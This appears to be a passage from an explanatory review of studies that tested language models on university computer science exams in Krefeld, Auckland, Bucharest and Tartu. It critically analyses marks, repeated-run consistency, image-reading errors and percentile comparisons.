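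ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, averaged 79.9% over the ten modules and passed nine. GPT-4 averaged 80.2%, but Krüger and Gref got access to it late and tested it on only six modules. BingAI, a Microsoft chatbot that also ran on GPT-4, averaged 68.4% and passed eight of ten. Two small open models, with 7 billion parameters each, scored 12.3% and 10.8% and passed none.

The averages make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 look equal, but the six modules included the two on which GPT-3.5 did worst. These are the marks on the modules that all three systems took:

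| Module | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | BingAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed systems | 78.5% | 95.5% | 70% |
| Data network management | 51.9% | 65.4% | 47.1% |
| Numerical analysis (oral) | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Data science (oral) | 99% | 94% | 81% |
| Software engineering | 78.1% | 82.9% | 56.7% |
| Real-time systems | 29.4% | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| Simple average | 71.2% | 77.8% | 57.7% |

On the same modules, GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than GPT-3.5 and 20 points higher than BingAI, which used the same underlying model as GPT-4. Krüger and Gref found that BingAI gave the shortest answers and often ignored parts of a question. A mark in such a test therefore applies to the product as users receive it, and may not predict how well another product built on the same model would do.

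The marks are less reliable than they look. Krüger and Gref applied the professors' marking schemes themselves, apparently knowing which model had written each answer. They left out some tasks with images and adjusted the total. The oral exams and the distributed systems exam used questions from practice questionnaires, which may be more predictable than real exam questions. Krüger and Gref included no first-semester modules because the professors did not give full approval or supply the material. Each model answered each question only once, so GPT-3.5's five-point lead in data science could easily be luck, as they acknowledge.

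The failure in real-time systems is less likely to be bad luck, since all three systems scored far below the 50% pass mark. The exam is mostly calculations, such as working out how a processor divides its time between tasks. One long question requires a proof in which each result depends on the one before, so an early mistake carries through the rest. GPT-3.5 used the correct formula for an average running time but got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4 got that calculation right but miscalculated early in the long proof.

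Krüger and Gref concluded that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 could complete the degree, despite averages of about 80%. A student must pass each required module, so 99% in data science can't make up for 29.4% in real-time systems. The MIT paper gave a single percentage for a random mixture of questions from many courses, so it could not have shown a failure of this kind even if the marking had been sound. Krüger and Gref suggested connecting the models to a calculating program such as Wolfram Alpha, which would probably have helped with the arithmetic.

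## Computer graphics questions with text and images

The EPFL and Krefeld tests left out many questions with diagrams. That doesn't work in computer graphics, where even the questions without a picture are mostly about shapes, positions and light. Two 2024 studies from the University of Auckland used exam questions from a computer graphics course. In *More Than Meets the AI*, Feng, Denny and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the questions as text, and it scored 42.1%. In *An Eye for an AI*, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave them to GPT-4o, which also accepts images, and it scored 50.1%. On ten easier questions, GPT-4o scored 62.0%.

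### Converting the questions and judging the code

The 101 questions come from the mid-semester tests and final exams of 2022 and 2023. Sixty-eight are multiple choice and 33 ask for code. The researchers copied the wording and wrote every formula in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, so that expressions such as 2×3 always reached the model in the same form.

GPT-4 got a written description in place of each picture, while GPT-4o answered each of these questions both with the picture and with the description. The descriptions gave the model some information that students had to find by looking at the pictures. For example, one question shows an image shifted on a grid, and its description gives the new corners as (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 4).

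Under the course's own marking rules, a program earned marks only if it passed every test case in the automated system. Feng, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *From Automation to Cognition*, list four things that such a system can check: the picture a program draws, the values its functions return, the settings it leaves in OpenGL (a standard library of drawing commands), and the code itself. All-or-nothing marking is much harsher than the partial credit that kept GPT-3.5 above the pass mark in Tübingen.

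GPT-4o often repeated code that the course system already supplied, and the researchers deleted the repeated code before running the tests. They didn't correct other mistakes, such as the wrongly written calls to supplied functions in more than 40 of GPT-4o's 550 programming answers. For example, GPT-4o wrote `v1.dot(v2)` where the question specified `dot(v1, v2)`.

### One attempt or ten

Because students could resubmit without penalty, one success in ten attempts would have earned full marks. Feng and colleagues therefore report two figures for programming questions, the average over single attempts and the share solved at least once in ten:

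| Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 53.5% | 62.6% |
| Programming, one attempt | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Programming, ten attempts | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Without images | 60.0% | 67.9% |
| With images, described in words | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| With images, shown | not tested | 29.4% |
| All questions | 42.1% | 50.1% |

With ten attempts instead of one, GPT-4 nearly doubled its programming score and GPT-4o gained 19 points. The ten-attempt score, a form of pass@k, is more relevant to a student who can resubmit, while the one-attempt score is a closer measure of the model's reliability.

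The chance of being right every time, pass^k, must be lower still. GPT-4o's 175 successes on programming questions all came from 28 of the 55 sets of ten attempts. Since each of those 28 sets had at least one success, GPT-4o can have been right all ten times on at most 16 sets, or 29% of the 55, and possibly on far fewer.

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 when given one attempt at each question and slightly worse when given ten. On the questions each model solved at least once, GPT-4 succeeded in about half of its attempts and GPT-4o in a little over 60%. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more consistent on the questions it can do, but add that the difference may be due to chance.

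Luck also affects the ten-attempt score. One exam question asks for code that finds where a ray of light hits a sphere with a slice cut off. GPT-4 had failed it in all 30 attempts across two studies. GPT-4o solved it once in ten attempts with the description and once in ten with the picture, so it counted as solved both times. If its true chance was 10% per attempt, it would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. The result is still impressive, since fewer than 5% of students solved the question in an exam with unlimited attempts.

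The rise from GPT-4's 42.1% to GPT-4o's 50.1% is uncertain. GPT-4o's total counts every question with an image twice, once with a description and once with the picture. If each question is counted once, GPT-4o scores 57% with descriptions or 55% with pictures. GPT-4's scores of 60.0% on 67 questions and 36.5% on 34 average out at about 52%, not 42.1%. The 53.6% on programming questions also cannot be a share of 33 questions, because 17 correct answers would give 51.5% and 18 would give 54.5%. The two studies probably counted or selected the questions differently. The scores for each category are a better guide, though the same doubt applies to them. GPT-4o scores eight or nine points higher on multiple choice and on questions without images, but no higher on questions with described images.

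Neither total is close to Codex's performance in a first course, where it ranked in the top quarter. In the group's later ray tracing study, GPT-4 could not consistently match an average student in the graphics course.

### How much the pictures mattered

GPT-4o scored 67.9% on questions without images and about a third on questions with them. Part of this gap comes from question format, since 56 of the 67 questions without images are multiple choice, compared with 12 of the 34 with images. GPT-4o did better on multiple-choice questions, and could sometimes guess the answer.

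If GPT-4o had scored its average for each type of question whether or not there was an image, the mix of question types alone would have given it about 58% on questions without images and 43% on questions with them, a gap of 15 points. The actual gap was 35 points. The other 20 could come from the images, but they could also come from harder questions, since examiners tend to add an image when the situation is complicated.

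Comparing the two versions of the same question avoids this problem. GPT-4o answered 35.6% of the questions correctly with descriptions and 29.4% with pictures, a difference of 21 answers out of 340. Having a person describe the picture therefore helped only a little. Nearly two thirds of the answers were wrong even when the description gave the relevant details, so misreading the pictures probably didn't cause most of the errors.

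GPT-4 correctly answered only 36.4% of the questions about ray tracing, a way of making realistic images by following rays of light through a scene. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did badly on programming questions that ask the student to move, turn or resize a three-dimensional object.

### The orange arrow

The ten easier questions require almost no knowledge of graphics. One shows several coloured arrows in three dimensions, drawn from two viewpoints, and asks which of them lies in the same plane as two grey arrows.

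A single drawing can't settle whether three arrows lie in one plane. If the grey arrows run along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an arrow along (1, 1, 0) lies in their plane and an arrow along (1, 1, 1) sticks out of it, but the two look identical from directly above. The drawing from the other viewpoint shows the difference. With coordinates, a short calculation is enough, because three arrows lie in one plane exactly when the determinant of their coordinates is zero. The determinant is 0 with the arrow (1, 1, 0) and 1 with the arrow (1, 1, 1).

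GPT-4o answered "orange" in all ten attempts, sometimes along with the correct answer, blue. It may have misread the drawings, for example by putting the tip of the orange arrow in the wrong place, or it may have read both drawings correctly and then reasoned as if one were enough. Feng and colleagues blame its geometric reasoning, which is plausible, but they had no version of the question that gave the coordinates in words. A wrong answer to such a version could have ruled out misreading as the cause.

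Another of the easy questions asks how many objects are in a scene, and how many are cubes, spheres and cylinders. GPT-4o got this right twice in ten attempts, and most of its wrong answers gave the number of cylinders as four. When asked only about the cylinders, it was right nine times in ten. It could evidently see the cylinders well enough to count them, but did so less reliably when it also had to count the other objects.

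One exam question asks the student to map a flat picture onto the faces of a solid. GPT-4 solved it consistently from a description that included the coordinates of the faces. GPT-4o, which had to read the coordinates off the picture, solved it once in ten attempts. Reading the picture seems to be the hard part, although the two results come from different models.

The other question shows a coloured cube before and after a transformation, describes the transformation in words, and asks for the code that performs it. The solution is three lines, one each to rotate, resize and move the cube, but all 40 attempts by GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed. Since the models didn't need the picture to know the transformation, faulty reasoning is a likelier cause than misreading the image. One easy mistake is to put the commands in the wrong order, because OpenGL applies the last command written first. The order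 matters because doubling a point at position 1 and then moving it by 2 puts it at 4, while moving it first puts it at 6.

### Ray tracing without pictures

A third study from the same group, *Can GPT-4 Trace Rays?* (Feng, Wünsche and colleagues, 2024), shows how GPT-4 reasons about geometry when there is no picture to misread. Its ten ray tracing questions are written entirely in words, and GPT-4 attempted each one ten times. Every question asks for a function that takes a ray's starting point O and direction D and returns the distance t at which the ray O + tD first hits a given object, or −1 if it misses.

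In ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 solved the sphere nine times, the disc eight times and the square seven times. It solved the cube, the ellipsoid, a pair of spheres and a plane with a triangular hole four times each, and a four-sided shape with a circular hole twice. It never solved the cylinder or the cut sphere. Overall, it succeeded in 42% of attempts and solved 80% of the questions at least once, but it solved no question all ten times.

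One frequent mistake was to report a hit on an object behind the camera. Take a sphere of radius 1 centred at (0, 0, 0), and a ray that starts at (0, 0, 3) and points directly away from it, along (0, 0, 1). After distance t the ray is at (0, 0, 3 + t), which is on the sphere when (3 + t)² = 1, so t is −2 or −4. Both are negative, so the ray would have to travel backwards to reach the sphere, and the function should report a miss. Many of GPT-4's programs solved the equation correctly but did not discard the negative answers.

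GPT-4 failed on the cylinder for another reason. In all ten attempts it handled the curved side but left out the flat top and bottom, so a ray coming straight down from above hit nothing. These mistakes are consistent with knowing the standard equations but not checking them against the shape. GPT-4 was better at writing such questions than at answering them. Of the 100 that Feng and colleagues had it write, 67 were fit to use in an exam unchanged.

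### Parsons problems and drawn data structures

Some teachers hoped that putting questions into images would stop students from copying answers. Hou, Man and colleagues (2023), in *More Robots are Coming*, tested this with Parsons problems. They took six problems, drew each in the layouts of four teaching programs, and gave each of the 24 images five times to GPT-4V and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4V solved the problem in 116 of 120 attempts (96.7%) and Bard in 83 (69.2%).

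Parsons problems shown as images are much easier for models than graphics questions because the images show text. Once a model has read the lines of code, it no longer needs the image, and putting the lines in order is an exercise for beginners. GPT-4V seems to have read the text correctly every time. Its four errors were all on the same problem, where it rewrote a line instead of copying it. Bard also rewrote lines. In a problem where Sunday is day 0 and Saturday is day 6, it changed the weekend condition `day == 0 or day == 6` to `day > 5`, which leaves out Sunday.

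The prompt made a large difference. GPT-4V succeeded about half the time when the researchers simply asked it to solve the problem in the image. The final prompt explained what a Parsons problem is, warned that some lines were not needed, and told the model to extract the text first. The researchers tuned this prompt on ten combinations of problem and layout, apparently from the same 24 used in the test, so 96.7% probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy.

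Because Hou and colleagues report the result for every image, one can count the successes in the same three ways as for the graphics questions:

| Test | Single attempts | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 24 Parsons images, 5 attempts each | 96.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Bard, 24 Parsons images, 5 attempts each | 69.2% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, 10 ray tracing questions, 10 attempts each | 42.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
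| GPT-4o, 55 sets of graphics programming attempts, 10 each | 31.8% | 50.9% | at most 29.1% |

Bard and GPT-4 answered a similar number of questions correctly at least once, so they pose a similar threat to an exam with free resubmission. But Bard was right on all five attempts for half of its images, while GPT-4 was not right on all ten attempts for any of its questions. Five correct answers in a row are easier to get than ten, but Bard was more reliable even allowing for that.

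Trees and graphs are harder to read than Parsons problems because their meaning depends on the lines between the points. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Gutierrez, Angelikas and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that produced 9,072 tasks on drawings with three to nine points. The drawings were new, so no model can have seen them in training. Each task was to list the points in the order a standard algorithm visits them or to list which points are connected.

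GPT-4o got 77.8% of the tree tasks right on one try and 87.6% within three. On graph tasks, it got 33.0% on one try and 44.7% within three. The best model on graphs, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 56.2% within three tries. Claude 3 Opus, which had narrowly beaten GPT-4V on the written exams in Karlsruhe, got only 38.7% of the tree tasks right on one try, about half of GPT-4V's 77.8%.

The number of lines in the drawing affected the scores most, far more than the colour of the points or the thickness of the lines. A tree with nine points always has eight lines, while a graph with nine points can have up to 36, many of them crossing. Gutierrez and colleagues also point out that a tree has its root at the top, whereas the starting point of a graph can be anywhere on the page.

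A model hardly needs the picture for some tree tasks. GPT-4o did best on binary search trees (82.3% on one try), in which smaller numbers always go to the left and larger ones to the right. One of the tasks asks for the in-order sequence of the numbers, which in such a tree is ascending order. A model can therefore answer correctly by reading the numbers and sorting them, without looking at the lines that connect them.

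Graphs are harder for models even without a drawing. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), which tested models on data structure operations and included some that take only text, found them reliable on binary search trees. Accuracy fell by more than 30% on red-black trees, which have extra rules to keep them balanced, and the models did even worse at visiting the points of a graph. In one long graph task, all of GPT-4.1's errors came from dropping points partway through. The gap between trees and graphs in Gutierrez and colleagues' results is therefore probably due to both reading the drawings and reasoning about the structures.

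### Diagrams in 2025 and 2026

Models have become much better at reading diagrams since GPT-4o. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) tested models on physics problems that can be solved only with information from the diagram, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in both mechanics and electromagnetism.

On harder exams the diagrams still cost marks, and some models lose far more than others. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, used 433 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering, of which 171 have a figure. They ran the models in October 2025:

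| Model | Without a figure | With a figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 53.5% |

The four models score almost the same on text-only questions but differ by almost 20 points on questions with figures. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low in electrical engineering only because 61% of its questions have figures, compared with 23% in computer engineering. Within computer engineering, GPT-5 got about 83% on questions without a figure and 66% on questions with one. As in Auckland, the questions with figures may be harder in themselves, and the researchers had no text-only versions of them.

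Each question appeared in Persian and English, which gives a rough check of model reliability. The models' total scores were nearly the same in the two languages, but each model got 14% to 20% of the questions right in only one language. Each version ran only once, so some of these differences would probably have appeared between two runs in the same language. The models may also have had access to web search.

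A model can answer a question with a picture correctly even if it misread the picture. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports that, in a manual check, 29.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers contained a mistake about what was in the image. Marking only the final answer, as the Auckland system and multiple-choice tests do, misses such mistakes.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) separates errors in reading a drawing from errors in reasoning about it. The drawings include grids of points with some of the connecting lines missing, and the questions ask for counts, such as the number of spanning trees (sets of lines that link all the points without forming a loop) or the number of routes from one corner to the other that visit no point twice. The model writes down the drawing's structure before it answers. If the structure is exactly right but the answer is wrong, the error is in the calculation.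 In a control, the model gets the correct structure as text, without the picture.

The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash on a low reasoning setting, made 144 errors. In 115 of them, it had read the drawing exactly. It also got the other 29 questions wrong when given the structure as text, so a correct reading would not have been enough there either.

The best predictor of an error was the size of the answer. One grid of four rows by five columns has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 routes between the corners. Counting routes is the harder problem in theory, because no known fast method works for all drawings, but the model's odds of an exact count fell by a factor of 2.38 each time the answer grew tenfold. It got only 2 of 292 answers above a million right. Letting it reason for ten times as long raised the answer size it could handle about a thousandfold.

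When the model may write a program to do the counting, the remaining difficulty is reading the picture. Given the exact structure as text, it got 57 of 60 counts right on grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points. In a single reading of a large grid, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. A second reading helped little because the model tended to miss the same lines again. It copied 57 of 96 grids exactly when it read the upright picture twice and used close-ups to settle disagreements. It copied 86 exactly when the repeat reading used a copy of the picture turned on its side.

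A grid with 100 points is much larger than the drawings examiners usually set, such as the graphs in the Bucharest algorithms exam or the screenshots in the Tartu Java course. Liu's results suggest that a strong model in 2026 mostly reads simple line drawings of exam size correctly, and that a student can remove much of the remaining difficulty by letting it run code. However, Liu's drawings were flat grids with numbered points, whereas the questions that GPT-4 and GPT-4o got wrong in Auckland were about solid objects seen in perspective.

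## An advanced algorithms exam in Bucharest taken repeatedly

GPT-3.5 passed the algorithms exam in Tübingen by half a point, but it took the exam only once, so its mark on a second attempt is unknown. In a later study at the University of Bucharest, *From Struggle (06-2024) to Mastery (02-2025) LLMs Conquer Advanced Algorithm Exams*, Dumitran, Moroianu and Alexe (2025) tested 18 models on an algorithms exam and had three of them take it five times each. The models ranged from the small Mistral 7B to o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025.

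The exam has eleven problems, mostly about graphs. The students took it in Romanian, and the researchers also translated it into English. They gave each model the entire exam in a single request to see whether it could keep track of a long task with many parts. For most models they used the ordinary chat window, default settings and a short neutral prompt. The course instructor marked every answer, and the paper does not mention blinding.

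A single request is harder than the 19 separate conversations in Tübingen. Some models that reason at length before answering reached their output limit while working on problem 3, so they probably lost marks on later problems too.

The points on the exam paper add up to 90. Romanian exams usually add ten free points, and the marks fit this: the models' average marks by problem add up to 42.6, while the 14 models in the researchers' ranking have an average total of 53.2. If so, o3-mini's 86.6 means that it earned 76.6 of the 90 points, or 85%. These are some of the totals:

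| Model | Mark | Percentile among students |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.6 | 98 |
| o1 | 73.5 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.3 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.7 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 49.5 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.0 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 27.0 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.0 | 2 |

Dumitran and colleagues write that models from January and February 2025 consistently rank in the top 15% of the class, but their table doesn't support "consistently". DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 Max, both from January 2025, did worse than most students, and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro from February reached only the 64th percentile. The best models have still clearly improved, since o3-mini scored almost three times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023.

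### What a percentile depends on

Like Codex's rank in its class, a percentile depends on who else took the exam. Suppose 100 students took the exam and 40 scored below GPT-4o, putting it at the 40th percentile. If 20 of those 40 had dropped the course before the exam, GPT-4o would have beaten 20 of 80 students, and the same answers would have put it at the 25th percentile.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source for that figure in OpenAI's report, but the figure roughly matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the chart for a July sitting, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimates that it is at the 62nd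 percentile among first-time takers and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed.

The class in Bucharest was probably strong, since about 5% of the students had taken part in Romania's national computer science olympiad. Dumitran and colleagues infer that o3-mini is likely in the top 1% nationwide. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about students who never sat the exam, and the paper doesn't give the class size.

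Percentile ranks also exaggerate some differences in score and understate others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.2 points more than GPT-4o but ranked 13 places higher, because many students had marks near the middle. o3-mini scored 13.1 points more than o1 but ranked only nine places higher.

### Where the students did better

The researchers also compared average marks on each problem:

| Problem | Points | Students | Models |
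|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the largest bipartite part of a drawn graph | 5 | 4.11 | 1.21 |
| 2. Carry out breadth-first search | 5 | 4.21 | 3.59 |
| 3. Find a route that uses every line once | 7.5 | 6.06 | 3.38 |
| 4. Find the critical points of a graph | 7.5 | 4.30 | 3.21 |
| 5. Carry out the Floyd–Warshall algorithm | 5 | 2.43 | 2.59 |
| 6. Carry out Prim's algorithm | 5 | 4.34 | 2.76 |
| 7. Judge a spanning tree algorithm and prove the verdict | 5 | 1.67 | 2.94 |
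| 8. Maximum flow | 12.5 | 7.68 | 2.82 |
| 9. Proofs about graphs | 15 | 4.78 | 7.53 |
| 10. Longest common subsequence of two words | 7.5 | 1.96 | 4.32 |
| 11. Design an algorithm for a route through a mine | 15 | 5.04 | 8.29 |

A graph is bipartite if its points can be split into two groups so that every line joins a point in one group to a point in the other. On problem 1, DeepSeek-R1 put points 7 and 8 in the same group, although a line joins them. GPT-4o replied that no sufficiently large bipartite part seemed to exist. That can't be right, because any two joined points form one. o3-mini gave a valid answer.

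The widest gap was on problem 8. The student gets a network of pipes with capacities and a starting flow, and must repeatedly find the shortest route that still has room, push as much as possible along it and update the network. A mistake in one round carries into every later round. GPT-3.5 did badly on this sort of hand calculation in Tübingen.

Dumitran and colleagues attribute the models' low marks on problems 1 and 3 to the need to analyse a graph visually. The paper doesn't explain how the models received the drawings, and several of the 18 models accept only text. As with the orange arrow in Auckland, there is no text version of the problems to help separate misreading from bad reasoning. Problem 2 uses the same drawing as problem 1, and the models got 72% of its marks, so reading the drawing can't be the whole difficulty.

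Models beat students on proofs, the string problem and algorithm design. Problem 10 was to fill in a standard table for the Romanian words *cerceta* and *retea*, and students averaged 26% of the marks on it. Since the last three problems were among the students' worst, some students may have run out of time.

In problem 11, explorers must cross a mine using as little dynamite as possible, and half the marks are for the running time. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route, but a faster search handles steps that need dynamite separately from those that don't. o3-mini found the faster method only after the researchers showed it an answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

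These averages combine o3-mini with models that scored below 30, so they reflect the typical model of the time. That model lost almost 10 points on problem 8 alone, while o3-mini lost only about 13 points on the whole exam.

### Five runs of the same exam

For the repeated runs, Dumitran and colleagues chose three models that had done reasonably well. Each took the exam in five separate sessions, and the instructor marked each attempt independently. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published means and standard deviations:

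| Model | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.6 | 2.41 | 84 to 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.9 | 2.70 | 67 to 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.7 | 16.95 | 33 to 75 |

The standard error of a mean over five runs is the standard deviation divided by √5. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, rather than the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For Sonnet, this is 2.78 × 16.95 / √5, or about 21 points either way.

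The researchers explain that four of Sonnet's runs scored around 50 and one scored 77. On that description, a study that ran Sonnet once would have had a four in five chance of placing it near the 40th percentile, level with GPT-4o, and a one in five chance of placing it near the 90th, ahead of o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either way, it would have reported a single mark, with no sign that Sonnet's scores varied so much.

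The description doesn't quite fit the numbers. If the mean was 53.7 and the best run scored 77, the other four averaged about 48. If all four had been close to 48, the standard deviation would be about 13. For it to be 16.95, those four must have had a standard deviation of roughly 12 among themselves. Either Sonnet's marks varied widely in general, so the 77 was not such an outlier, or one of the figures is wrong.

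Most of the other models appear to have had only one run in each language, so the paper gives no way to tell whether o1's 73.5 was a typical mark or a lucky one.

Five runs are enough to establish that o3-mini is better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on this exam, and that Sonnet's marks varied more than theirs. They are too few to tell whether o3-mini or Gemini is steadier, because the true standard deviation behind an observed 2.41 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.9. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, there is also a 59% chance that none of the five will. Some of the variation may come from the instructor, who marked fifteen long scripts and probably would not always have given identical answers the same mark.

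More runs of this exam would not show how the models would do on next year's. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition helps with such predictions. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and marked the programs with the site's own judge. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Repetition can only average out luck on the remaining fifth, so even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. That is far less than in Miller's example, where the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The researchers recommend two or three runs to find out how large the random part is, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

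The number of questions also affects how much a total score varies between runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested knowledge of a method for organising software projects, ran its whole question set five times for each model and prompt. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models never changed. Results from programming contests, which have few problems each, are much less stable. *When Elo Lies* (2026) put models through the same eight contests three times and gave them chess-style ratings. MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832 after one run and 1483 after another, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948.

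Dumitran and colleagues also tested whether models could use several earlier answers to produce a better one. Giving a model three of its own attempts brought little improvement, and Sonnet scored 8.7 points below its average, which is well within its normal variation. Giving it attempts by three different models raised Sonnet's score by 13.8 points, Gemini's by 12.1 and DeepSeek-R1's by 15.0. But those attempts included o3-mini's, and all three models still scored below o3-mini's own average, so a student would have done better using o3-mini alone.

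### Romanian and English

The six models released before September 2024 averaged 27.3 on the Romanian exam and 36.3 on the English one. The twelve newer models averaged 58.0 and 57.3. Dumitran and colleagues take this as evidence that older models were biased towards English and that multilingual training has improved.

The trend is plausible, but the nine-point gap comes mostly from two models. GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher in English, and Mistral 7B scored 19 points higher. The other four older models scored an average of 1.9 points higher in English, though two of them did better in Romanian. With so few models and such uneven differences, the 95% interval for the older models' average gap runs from about −4 to 22 points.

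Each of these gaps also includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model's marks vary as much as Sonnet's did, two runs in the same language will often differ by 20 points or more. GPT-4o may have been much worse in Romanian, or may have had one bad run. Several runs in each language would show which.

The newer models have a small gap between languages on average, but some individual models have large gaps in opposite directions. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 14.5 points higher in Romanian, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 9.8 points higher in English. The Flash figure and o3-mini's 5.7-point lead in English are averages over several runs, so these two gaps are more likely to be real.

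The percentiles also depend on language. The students took the exam in Romanian, but the ranking mostly uses the models' English marks. GPT-4o's 49.5 in English put it at the 40th percentile, while its 22 in Romanian would have put it at about the 2nd. Gemini 2.0 Pro's Romanian mark would have raised it from the 64th to about the 88th. The English marks are still relevant, because a student who wanted to cheat could have had the questions translated first. But they come from a different version of the exam than the one the students took.

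### Are better models more consistent?

Dumitran and colleagues conclude that consistency and performance are strongly correlated and that improved models are more consistent. Their evidence is the table of three models. Even if consistency had nothing to do with marks, the two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. Since the standard deviations of o3-mini and Gemini are practically the same, the claim depends entirely on Sonnet.

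The choice of models also favours the claim. The researchers left out weak models because nobody wants a tutor that is consistently wrong. But a model that fails every problem every time has a standard deviation of zero, so the claim can't hold over the whole range of ability. Variation is probably greatest among middling models, which solve many problems on some attempts but not others.

Zhou and colleagues' programming problems show roughly this pattern. The last column below is calculated from their figures for how much the five runs on each problem differ:

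| Model | Runs passed | Problems passed on all five runs | Standard deviation of the total between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 75.8% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 67.7% | 2.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 36.4% | 3.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 1.7 points |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 32.3% | 1.1 points |

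The three least accurate of the 16 models had the steadiest totals, and Qwen-Turbo's was the steadiest. These figures come from a 99-problem test. On an exam with eleven problems of the same kind, marked right or wrong, the standard deviations would be three times as large, about 3 points for Qwen-Turbo and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded questions and found a similar result among larger models, whose accuracy and consistency rose together (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers (−0.51). All three Bucharest models would probably count as large, so their result may hold for strong models but not in general.

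There is better support for the narrower claim that stronger models are more dependable on the questions they can solve at all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved such questions more often on repeated tries in every benchmark it used except one about health. In the agent tests in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), however, even the leading models did not reliably become more consistent in whether they succeeded, and reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

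*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is not a computer science exam, but it has 20 runs per question, so it can be used to examine both claims. Of its 100 questions, GPT-5.5 solved 75 at least once and 27 every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 at least once and 5 every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once and 1 every time. Among the questions each model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 was by far the most consistent. It also had the most questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others, 48 against 35 for Gemini and 43 for Claude, because there were far fewer questions it never solved.

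## A Java course in Tartu tested in 2025 and again in 2026

Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre, of the University of Tartu in Estonia, gave chatbots the tests and exam questions from a first-year Java course, and a year later gave the same questions to newer chatbots. ChatGPT's exam mark rose from 23.82 to 31.01 out of 33; the students had averaged 26.9. Savelka and colleagues had already tested successive models on one set of 530 multiple-choice questions, but the Tartu questions also include writing whole programs, and student marks are available for comparison.

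The course teaches object-oriented programming. A class is the plan for one kind of object, and its functions are called methods. One test requires a program for renting out computers, with classes for a person, a laptop and a tablet.

### The same questions a year apart

*How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, which was free, and Microsoft Copilot, whose paid version Tartu's students get through the university. For *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (2026), Lepp and Kaimre asked the students which chatbots they used and tested the five most common: ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Copilot. They used the free versions of all but Copilot. Of the students who answered, 87.8% had used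 a chatbot in the course at least once.

The researchers pasted in the original Estonian text with default settings and no extra instructions. The course instructor marked only the first answer, using the same marking scheme as for students. Neither paper mentions blinding, though most of the exam questions have fixed right answers.

The course has two programming tests, worth 16 points each, and a final exam. Students have 105 minutes for each test and may run their programs. For the exam they have 60 minutes, may not run code and can't return to an earlier question. Each chatbot wrote programs for three versions of each test. The exam draws its questions at random from a bank, so the researchers gave each chatbot ten questions from each of 14 sets and added up the averages. Every total also includes one point for the exam's declaration of honesty.

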